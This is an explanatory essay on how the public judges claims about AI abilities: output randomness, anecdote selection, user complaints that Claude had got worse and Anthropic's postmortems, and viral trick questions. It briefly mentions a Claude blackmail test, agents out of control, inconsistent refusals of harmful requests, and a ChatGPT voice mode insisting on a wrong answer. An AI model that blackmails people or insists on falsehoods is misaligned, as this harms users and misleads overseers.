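# How non-experts settle disputes about what AI systems can do

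## What is in dispute, and how a non-expert can judge it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do something, such as write a working program or find a flaw in a contract. Companies make these claims when they release a model, and users make them when they post a screenshot of a chatbot doing something clever or stupid. Most people who read these claims have no training in testing AI, and they regularly see two reports that seem to contradict each other, though often both are true.

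In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models three attempts at each of twelve research problems. One problem is a search for signs of new physics in particle-collision data, scored from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers also scored two programs of their own. One used no knowledge of physics and got 0.33, and the other reproduced a published expert method and got 0.91. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.93 on its best attempt but averaged 0.53 over all three, so its other two attempts must have averaged about 0.33, roughly the score of the program that used no physics. People who watched different attempts could therefore truthfully give opposite reports, that Opus 5 beats the published method or that it falls far short of it.

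Other models showed the same pattern as Opus 5. When Avanesyan and colleagues counted only the best attempts on the four particle-physics problems, six of the eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.71. The averages differed much more, largely because some models failed more often than others. A single attempt can therefore mislead, though even three are too few to establish any model's failure rate.

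### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually uses these probabilities to pick one at random, so a different pick early on can lead to a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which used small, older models, a temperature of 0.7 produced a different text on almost every run.

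Two different texts can reach the same verdict, so *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) is more telling here because it counts right and wrong answers. It ran four small models twice on the same 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics questions, with the deliberate randomness switched off. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes still changed between runs, because the software that runs the models does not compute exactly the same thing each time.

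How much this matters depends on the task. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that a model's total score on multiple-choice questions like those used to certify project managers varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs, though it warns that a model can be consistently wrong. Answers to open-ended questions can vary more. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test in which Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had about 600 volunteers put 12 fixed requests for product recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Over 2,961 runs, ChatGPT and Google's AI each had less than a 1% chance of giving the same list twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

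*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) found similar variation when the evidence was fixed, where there is perhaps more reason to expect consistent answers than with brand lists, which are a matter of taste. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments ten times and asked, for instance, for the top three complaints. On average, fewer than a quarter of the themes in any two answers agreed, even after the researchers matched themes that differed only in wording. The paper promotes a rival design that gives more consistent answers, so its authors had a reason to pick a task on which the plain model is inconsistent, but the inconsistency is still hard to dismiss.

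So far the question and the model have stayed the same, but in public disputes they rarely do. People phrase the same request in different ways, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that scores drop significantly when a model gets credit only for questions it answers correctly under every phrasing. Settings also matter, so two people who both say they "asked Gemini" may have tested quite different things. In a pilot test, Avanesyan and colleagues varied only how much effort Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, put into reasoning. On a problem about measurements of the Sun's magnetic field, it scored zero in all three low-effort runs and averaged 0.81 at high effort. On another, which asks for a diagnosis of autism from brain scans, it scored 0.327 every time at medium effort and zero every time at high effort.

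Versions and tools can make an even larger difference. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment he had run at Anthropic. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, and Carlini wanted one good enough to build Linux, a widely used operating system. Early models of the Claude Opus 4 series could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not handle any big real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. This took 16 copies of the model working in parallel for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000, rather than a single request in a chat window. Even an ordinary subscription can involve a similar setup that the user doesn't see. Scientific American describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined,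 and notes that developers use further models to check the first one's work and prompt it to keep trying.

### What one example can prove

"Claude can write a compiler" is an existence claim, meaning that something has happened, or can happen, at least once. One genuine example proves it, however many people have failed to get the same result. "Claude writes good compilers" is a rate claim, about how often something happens, so a single example can't prove it. People blur the two in everyday speech because "can" usually implies some reliability. For example, "she can drive" usually means that she can be relied on to drive safely, not just that she once got home without an accident.

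It is much harder to show that a model cannot do a task than to show that it can. Two hundred failures in a row do not prove that the model can never succeed, but they do limit how high its success rate is likely to be. If the true rate were 1.5%, a run of 200 failures would happen only about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably lower than that. Such a model is useless at the task for most practical purposes, but a 1% success rate may be enough to make it dangerous, particularly if an attacker can retry freely.

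Researchers care about feats that barely succeed because such feats help them prepare for what later models will do reliably. Carlini says this is why he is testing "what LLMs can just barely achieve today". Outsiders misread his result if they take it as a description of the product, and so do critics who think the product's faults refute it.

A related distinction is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call the first its capabilities and the second its propensities. A claim about propensity is always a rate claim, because it concerns how often a model does something. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. The distinction matters most for reports about safety. *Evaluating Reliability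 Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often switched between refusing and complying when researchers repeated the same harmful request. A screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, if genuine, proves that this can happen, but neither it nor a screenshot of a polite refusal shows what the chatbot usually does.

### Two hundred tries

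Suppose that a model succeeds at a hard task 2% of the time, and that 200 people each try it once. On average, 4 of them succeed. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.018, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. Somebody will almost certainly be able to prove that the model can do the task, yet anyone who reads about the success and tries once to repeat it has only a 2% chance of succeeding. Ten tries give an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, and it takes 35 to make one more likely than not.

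The calculation assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. But four successes in 200 could also mean that four people had the newer version, or knew a phrasing that works every time, while the other 196 had no chance. The count is the same either way, so to tell which is true, the four who succeeded have to repeat their attempt, and some of the 196 have to copy it exactly, with the same version and settings.

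What the public sees depends on a further step, selection: the process by which some episodes get posted and spread while others stay unseen. Call the success rate p, the chance that someone posts a success s, and the chance that someone posts a failure f. Successes then make up this share of the posts:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If people post successes and failures at the same rate, the share of posts that show a success equals the model's success rate, p, and readers get an accurate picture. But people are less likely to post a failure at a task that everyone expects to be hard, because it is uninteresting. If 4 of 200 users succeed and all 4 post, but only 2 of the other 196 do, then two thirds of the posts show the model succeeding at a task it completes one time in fifty.

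The opposite can happen with an easy task. If 200 people try one that the model gets right 98% of the time, 4 of them see it fail. Those failures are funny, and if all 4 people post them while only 2 of the other 196 post, two thirds of the posts show the model failing at something trivial. Because people post what surprises them, a weak model can look strong on hard tasks and a strong model can look weak on easy ones.

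Each of these posts is an anecdote, a report of one episode chosen by the person who tells it. Readers lack the base rate, which is how often the thing happens across all relevant cases, including those that nobody reports. Psychologists have studied for decades how people weigh single stories against statistics, but here the statistic is often missing. A company that records ten demonstrations and publishes the best is also selecting, even if the video is genuine.

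### Three routes to an answer

The most direct way to check a capability claim is to try the system oneself. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a programmer outside Anthropic did this with Carlini's compiler, days after its release, and compared it with GCC, a standard compiler. Carlini's compiler compiled every C source file in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, but the build failed at linking, the stage that joins the compiled pieces into one program. This did not refute Carlini, who had already listed the linker among the parts that were still buggy and had used GCC's for his demonstration, but it showed how much the claim "can build Linux" depended on those caveats. Few readers could have run such a test. Trying a system oneself fails as a check when a person makes too few attempts, has the wrong version or no access, or cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one.

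A second route is to combine many people's reports, by vote or by some system for weighing their judgments. This averages out individual luck, and it would have revealed the 2% in the example if all 200 people had reported. It fails when the reports are a selected sample, or when the people reporting share a mistake or repeat one another. Ten thousand posts that all go back to one screenshot amount to one report, so where reports came from, and whether anyone can trace them, matters more than how many there are.

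The remaining option is to trust a source, which may be the developer, an outside expert, a journalist, or an independent evaluator. Independent evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test models or investigate incidents, such as the research organisation METR or the UK AI Security Institute. A source can be wrong or have something to sell, and someone who cannot test a claim will have trouble noticing. The developer is usually the best-informed source, but in a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026, 69% of American respondents said they trusted companies that develop AI only a little or not at all to do what is best. People could turn to independent experts instead, but research on trust in experts has to account for what people do when experts disagree.

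### The public that has to judge

The lay public here means everyone without professional expertise in evaluating AI, including many skilled users. A programmer who works with Claude all day knows a lot about how it handles one kind of task, but may know no better than anyone else how often it fails for other people.

Direct experience of chatbots is now common but far from universal. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. In 2024, when the question was slightly different, 33% used them. Far more people had used ChatGPT (44%) than Claude (6%), so when the public argues about Claude, nearly everyone is relying on other people's reports.

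People feel more knowledgeable about AI than these figures might suggest. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it, up from 64% two years earlier. A survey analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, offers some evidence that people can feel knowledgeable without being so. People who claimed more experience with AI held views much like those of people who did badly on the survey's knowledge questions. In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, 45% of Americans thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. Anyone who believes that will expect the same question to get the same answer, and will take two conflicting screenshots as proof that one is fake.

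Eight disputes from 2023 to 2026 allow the three routes to be compared with what turned out to be true. Each was argued in public, non-experts took part, and later evidence settled at least part of the question. Complaints that a chatbot has got worse, and trick questions that make one look foolish, begin with people trying things for themselves. Community Notes and Arena combine the judgments of many people. In mathematics, anyone with a computer can sometimes check a proof, while the disputes about Claude Mythos, the Claude blackmail test and AI agents out of control depend mostly on whom to believe. Choosing disputes that evidence later settled leaves out arguments that faded without being settled. Eight cases can show that a route sometimes works or sometimes fails, but not how often.

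## Has the model got worse? User complaints about Claude and ChatGPT

"Claude has got worse" means that the model fails more often now than it did before, so one bad answer today and one good answer last month are not enough to prove it. Users have made this complaint about most popular chatbots since 2023, usually based on their own experience, and they were sometimes right.

### 2023 and 2024: changed versions and rising standards

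In the summer of 2023, users complained that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had got worse. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed. Days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which many readers took as proof that the users were right. In their tests, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

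The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, though neither could tell primes from other numbers. The programming test had a similar flaw, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure even when the code was fine. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

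Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the number test with primes and non-primes mixed, and the score still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. They attribute the drop partly to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. This is arguably still a change in behaviour, since a different prompt might restore the ability. But a user whose usual prompt has stopped working, and who doesn't know what else to try, has in practice lost the ability.

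In August 2024, users made similar complaints about Claude. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post whose author had cancelled a subscription because Claude now forgot tasks and struggled with basic code. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation had found no widespread problem, and that the company had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the software that runs it. Anthropic had also denied such complaints that April, and outsiders could not check either denial.

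If the model had stayed the same, people's standards may have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose an answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The paper used only the 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

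Throughout 2024, voters who did choose an answer chose the stronger model's as often as before, so carelessness alone does not explain the trend. The same voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend was nearly as strong on easy questions, at 1.30 points a month, which suggests that a shift to harder questions does not explain most of it. The public records do not include the questions themselves, so the researchers relied on labels for topic and difficulty, which could miss a subtle change in what people asked.

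Rising standards can therefore make an unchanged model seem worse, and they probably explain some of the complaints of 2023 and 2024. They are a weaker explanation for sudden waves of complaints. A drift of under two points a month, spread across every model on the site, cannot explain why thousands of people turn against one product in the same two weeks.

### August and September 2025: faults that hit some users hard

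In 2025, Anthropic confirmed users' complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. The reports began in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, attributed the problem to three bugs in the systems that deliver Claude's answers.

From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. A routine change in how the company shared work between its servers later made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A separate error, introduced on 25 August, gave high probabilities to pieces of text that rarely belonged in the answer, so a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. The third bug came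 from a compiler and could make the software discard the most probable next piece of text.

The reports contradicted one another because the problem affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so one user could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

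Anthropic had seen the complaints but at first could not distinguish them from the usual ones. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also denied a popular theory, saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### March and April 2026: contradicted, then partly vindicated

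Users revived that theory the following spring, when complaints about Claude Code spread across Reddit, X and GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, they suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude, either to control costs or to free computing power for a stronger model it was testing. By 14 April, the business magazine Fortune had also covered the dispute, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

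The most substantial evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group. On 2 April she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a command). According to VentureBeat, she concluded that since February Claude had reasoned less, given up earlier, and started to edit code before studying it.

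Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, thanked her for the analysis but rejected its main conclusion. He explained that in February Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from the screen, which did not reduce the reasoning itself. He named two other changes that probably mattered. On 9 February the company had let the model decide how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort setting. He replied "This is false" to the broader accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code.

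Laurenzo had far too many records for chance to explain the pattern, but they came from one source, whose projects may have become harder during those weeks. Her estimate of how deeply Claude reasoned is the weakest part of her evidence, because Anthropic had changed how much of the reasoning users could see. The records of Claude giving up early and editing code without studying it are better evidence, because those actions are visible even when the reasoning is hidden.

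A benchmark result spread more widely but was much weaker evidence. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run used 6 tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks common to both, he put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, and most of that small difference came from one invented answer that nobody had tried to reproduce. The reported fall therefore came mostly from adding 24 harder tasks. If every task counted equally, Claude must have averaged about 64% on those, and there was no earlier score to compare.

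The forum posts were even weaker evidence of how often Claude failed. Tessl (2026) quotes a Reddit user who reported a major drop in quality "in the past week or so" and said nothing had changed on their side. Thousands of such posts can't establish the failure rate, because people who noticed nothing had little reason to write. But when a user describes a specific symptom, they are also claiming that a certain fault occurs, and a developer can try to reproduce it.

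On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that something had gone wrong. It named three changes to the product:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. | Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most people kept the new default. |
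| 26 March to 10 April | It began to delete old reasoning when someone resumed a session after an hour's break. A bug then deleted it again at every later turn. | Claude forgot why it was doing things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. |
| 16 to 20 April | It instructed the model to keep its messages short. | Code got worse, with a 3% drop on one of the tests Anthropic ran afterwards. |

Anthropic's checks had again missed the damage. Two unrelated experiments kept its engineers from noticing the deletion bug, and the instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing before release. The company said it could make the fixes because users had sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems but that "the models themselves were not to blame".

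The postmortem does not fully explain the decline Laurenzo reported. The instruction to be brief came two weeks after her post, so it cannot have caused what she saw, and the deletion bug was only a week old when she wrote. That leaves the lower effort setting as the main confirmed cause, but it dates from March, and she said the decline began in February. The change of 9 February might explain the earlier decline, though the postmortem doesn't mention it.

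Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, and many described the symptoms accurately. They were also right that one of the changes was deliberate, since Anthropic chose to make the model think less by default. But the company announced that choice in its list of changes and in a message inside the program, which doesn't fit a secret downgrade. The deletion bug was an accident, and Anthropic did not intend the harm from the brevity instruction. Anthropic also reported no fault in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, and a weakened model should have caused problems there too.

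Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic cut quality to save money. Only the company knows its motives, so its denial alone can't settle the matter. Users had some reason for suspicion, because on 26 March Anthropic had tightened usage limits at busy hours to cope with demand, a change it expected about 7% of users to notice. However, the change also shows that Anthropic was willing to ration computing power openly.

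### How many tasks it takes to notice a decline

Suppose that a model fails at 20% of someone's tasks and that a fault raises this to 25%. The user wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of tasks needed in each period is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real change. The middle bracket measures how much luck affects the results, and the last bracket is the size of the change. Because the formula squares that size, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

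So one user needs about 1,100 tasks before the change and 1,100 after it. At ten tasks a day, the user would have to keep careful records for more than three and a half months on each side, but the deletion bug lasted only 15 days. The brevity instruction lasted four days, enough for 40 tasks. With 40 tasks in each period, the failure rate would have to rise from 20% to about 48% for the user to have a good chance of detecting it.

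A fault that mostly affects a few people is much easier for them to spot. If someone stuck on the wrong server in August 2025 had seen failures rise from 20% to 60%, about 20 tasks before the change and 20 after would have been enough to detect it. Some users could therefore have been justified in feeling certain, even though the average user could not have noticed anything.

### How accurate first-hand impressions are

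Few people track their tasks, so most complaints rest on a feeling about how the work has gone. The evaluator METR compared such feelings with measurements in a trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The uncertainty range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so it may have been slight, but the gap between belief and measurement was about 40 percentage points.

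These were skilled people judging their own work, as were many who complained about Claude Code. But the programmers in the trial compared working with AI to working without it, while the people complaining compared one month with another. The programmers also erred in the tool's favour, so the trial gives no reason to think that people are generally too harsh on AI. It does show that someone can use a tool for hours and still be wrong about whether it helps.

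The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without it. This is another selection effect, which removed from the study the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

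Feelings about AI have meanwhile become more favourable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

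### Adding up impressions

Many people can have the impression that a model has got worse on a day when nothing has changed. Suppose that people hold a million Claude sessions a day, each made up of ten tasks, and that the model fails at 20% of tasks. By chance alone, six or more of the ten tasks will fail in about 6,400 of those sessions. If sessions are independent, about 4,300 of the people affected will have had at most two failures in their previous session. They will feel a sudden decline and be able to describe it in detail.

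If the failure rate rises to 25%, the number of these terrible sessions triples to about 19,700, although ordinary failures rise by only a quarter. A count of complaints could therefore in principle be a sensitive measure of decline, but people's willingness to complain also changes. If 1% of those with a terrible session post about it, the real decline raises the number of posts from about 64 to 197. If instead the failure rate stays the same and a popular post prompts 3% of them to write rather than 1%, the number rises to 191, which would look almost the same to readers of the forum.

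Records of the sessions would tell the two apart. Across ten million tasks, chance moves the overall failure rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the records include users who had no complaint. Someone still has to define failure sensibly and check that users haven't started bringing harder work. Programmers pooled some records in 2026. VentureBeat describes one who examined nearly 120,000 requests from two machines and argued that Claude Code now kept stored text for five minutes instead of an hour, which used up people's allowances faster. Anthropic confirmed that it had made a change in early March but denied that it was a step backwards, and the records could not settle that question.

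Complaints on Reddit that a chatbot has got worse can reflect more than a change in its ability. Dai, Garcia and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from the main forum for ChatGPT users in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), and found that 3.0% contained complaints of a recent drop in quality. The figure was 6.6% among posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT as a companion, and 1.0% among posts about using it for emotional support. In the week after OpenAI replaced the popular GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 27% of posts contained complaints about the new version, the removal of the old one or missing conversations. At least three in ten of these complaints involved an emotional bond with the chatbot. Losing a chatbot's familiar manner is a real loss, but a test of the model's ability would not detect it.

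*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after each major model release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and complaints of declining performance rose alongside complaints about forced upgrades and lost features. Sentiment improved after most Claude releases. The one exception was Claude 4.1, after which the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 points. Anthropic released that model on 5 August 2025, the day the first of that summer's bugs began. Some users may have blamed the new model for server faults, and nobody could have identified that mistake from the posts alone.

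### Asking the same questions again

The surest way to detect a decline is to give the system the same tasks before and after the suspected change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain why this needs much less data. Tasks that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which version is better, so the comparison can use only the tasks where the result flips. If performance hasn't changed, about as many results should flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A large excess of flips from right to wrong is evidence of a decline.

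In the paper's examples, about 10% of tasks typically flip. At that rate, detecting the five-point decline from the earlier example takes about 310 tasks, each run once in both periods, instead of 1,100 different tasks in each period. With large enough collections of questions, the researchers could confirm drops as small as 0.3%. BridgeMind's result was so weak because only six of its tasks had been run twice.

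An ordinary user can do a simple version of this. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot set-ups through their public websites, twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and rated 15 hypothetical reforms. Most of the variation was small. Two runs on the same day differed by about a third of a point for the Claude and Gemini set-ups. The same chatbot's answers a month apart usually differed less than same-day answers from two companies' chatbots.

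Three changes stood out against that steady background. In the middle of the month, when Mistral moved users to a new service, its chatbot became much less confident and wrote comments about three times as long. The only visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff date, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less valuable. Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days in mid-September. It went back to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released its successor, and Vasilyev could not find out why.

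Users who suspect that a company has changed a chatbot without telling them may well be right, since one man with a fixed list of questions found three unexplained or barely visible changes in a month. None was clearly a decline. The questions had no correct answers to score against, and in Mistral's case the new system agreed better with the other chatbots and contradicted itself less.

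## Trick questions: what people infer from one wrong answer

In August 2024 a one-line test of chatbots was spreading online: how many times does the letter r occur in "strawberry"? The answer is three, but most models said two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). One screenshot was enough to show the mistake, and anyone who doubted it could ask their own chatbot in a few seconds. By contrast, people can rarely check someone else's complaint that a chatbot has got worse, because it depends on a comparison with last month.

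### From "strawberry" to the car wash

Users found a similar question for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI promoted the model as a PhD-level expert in anything. The sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three instead of two, and repeated that answer each time he objected. Other people also got the wrong answer, but not consistently, according to the blog minimaxir (2025).

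The best-known trick question of 2026 is about a car wash. In February a user of the social network Mastodon wrote that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which is wrong because he needs the car there to wash it. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many of them. On a single try, 11 got it right. When he asked each model ten times, 5 were right every time, 33 were wrong every time and 15 varied. Perplexity's Sonar was among the 33, although it had been right on the single try.

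People can also be wrong about which model they are testing. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" contains three e's, when it contains four. The chatbot claimed to be running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. The video is therefore little evidence about GPT-6, though it does show the kind of answer voice mode users may get. Landymore doubts that many users know about these hidden arrangements.

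### Why the models failed

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into pieces called tokens and gives the model a number for each. GPT-4o gets "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The usual explanation for the wrong count is that models can't count letters they never see. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* suggests having the model list the letters and then count the r's in its list. OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through the word before answering, counted correctly without this help in 2024, though it took about 22 seconds. But Dataconomy (2025) reported that in December 2025, after the release of GPT-5.2, ChatGPT still answered that "strawberry" has two r's.

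Experiments only partly support the usual explanation, that tokens cause the miscounting. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) made models read the word one letter at a time and concluded from the results that tokens did not cause the miscounting. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models on a large set of strings of four to ten characters. How the software split a string into tokens was only weakly related to whether a model counted correctly. The length of the string and the number of times the letter occurred mattered more. GPT-4o got 89% of these counting questions right, more than most people would guess from the screenshots.

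The car wash mistake has a different cause. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance in the question for seven models whose inner probabilities they could read. Six preferred walking to the car wash when it was close, and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance in much the same way when the errand was to fetch a coffee. Mentioning the car wash pushed every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but at 50 metres this was usually too little to overcome the preference for walking. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

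A right answer can therefore mislead as much as a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested whether models had understood the hidden condition by writing 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes it, such as going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time the condition applied. But it made the same cautious choice in 18% of trials where the condition no longer applied, compared with 10% for human raters, so some of its right answers came from caution that would have been wrong without the condition.

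A model's answer can also depend on the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short set of reasoning steps and then asked about the car wash. With those steps alone, the model was right in all 100 trials of a check. With the same steps inside the long instructions of a commercial product, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one version and none of 20 with another.

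### What each side took the tests to prove

According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, many sceptics saw the car wash results as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent. Defenders replied that the errors had well-known technical causes. When a reader made that point about letter counting in a comment on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman answered that it didn't explain why developers kept applying their methods to problems where those methods were known to fail. Others advised Healy (2025) to reword his question about "blueberry". He was unimpressed, and rightly so, because users gain nothing by asking a question if they must already know the answer to word it correctly.

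The objection Wunderlich heard most often was that people would fail the car wash question too. He had a survey firm put it to 10,000 people, with "drive" and "walk" as the only options, and 71.5% chose "drive". The question is evidently harder than it looks, but only seven of the 53 models beat that figure over their ten tries.

How much people can infer about a model's general ability from this failure depends on how far it extends. The viral question exposed a real but fairly narrow weakness. Li and colleagues built a broader test of everyday choices with a hidden condition, such as whether to use a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. Across 14 models, the average score was 84%. It was 61.5% on questions like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination, and above 80% on every other type.

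In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with it only 54.8% of the time. The scores are lower partly because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed. The task also differs from a choice between two options. The researchers say the test does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

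Wu and colleagues also re-examined cases where a model had identified the problem but continued anyway. When they asked about the missing condition without the original task, models could often supply the relevant common sense. This is evidence against sceptics' conclusion that the models lack the knowledge, but users still need a model to apply that knowledge without a hint.

### How people generalise from one answer

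Most people who see a chatbot miscount letters want to know what else it will get wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people infer this the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′), a person's belief, after seeing how the model answered question x′, that it will answer another question, x, correctly. If b(x) is what the person believed beforehand, seeing the answer changes that belief by b(x | x′) − b(x).

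To measure this effect, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers favored pairs likely to have an effect.

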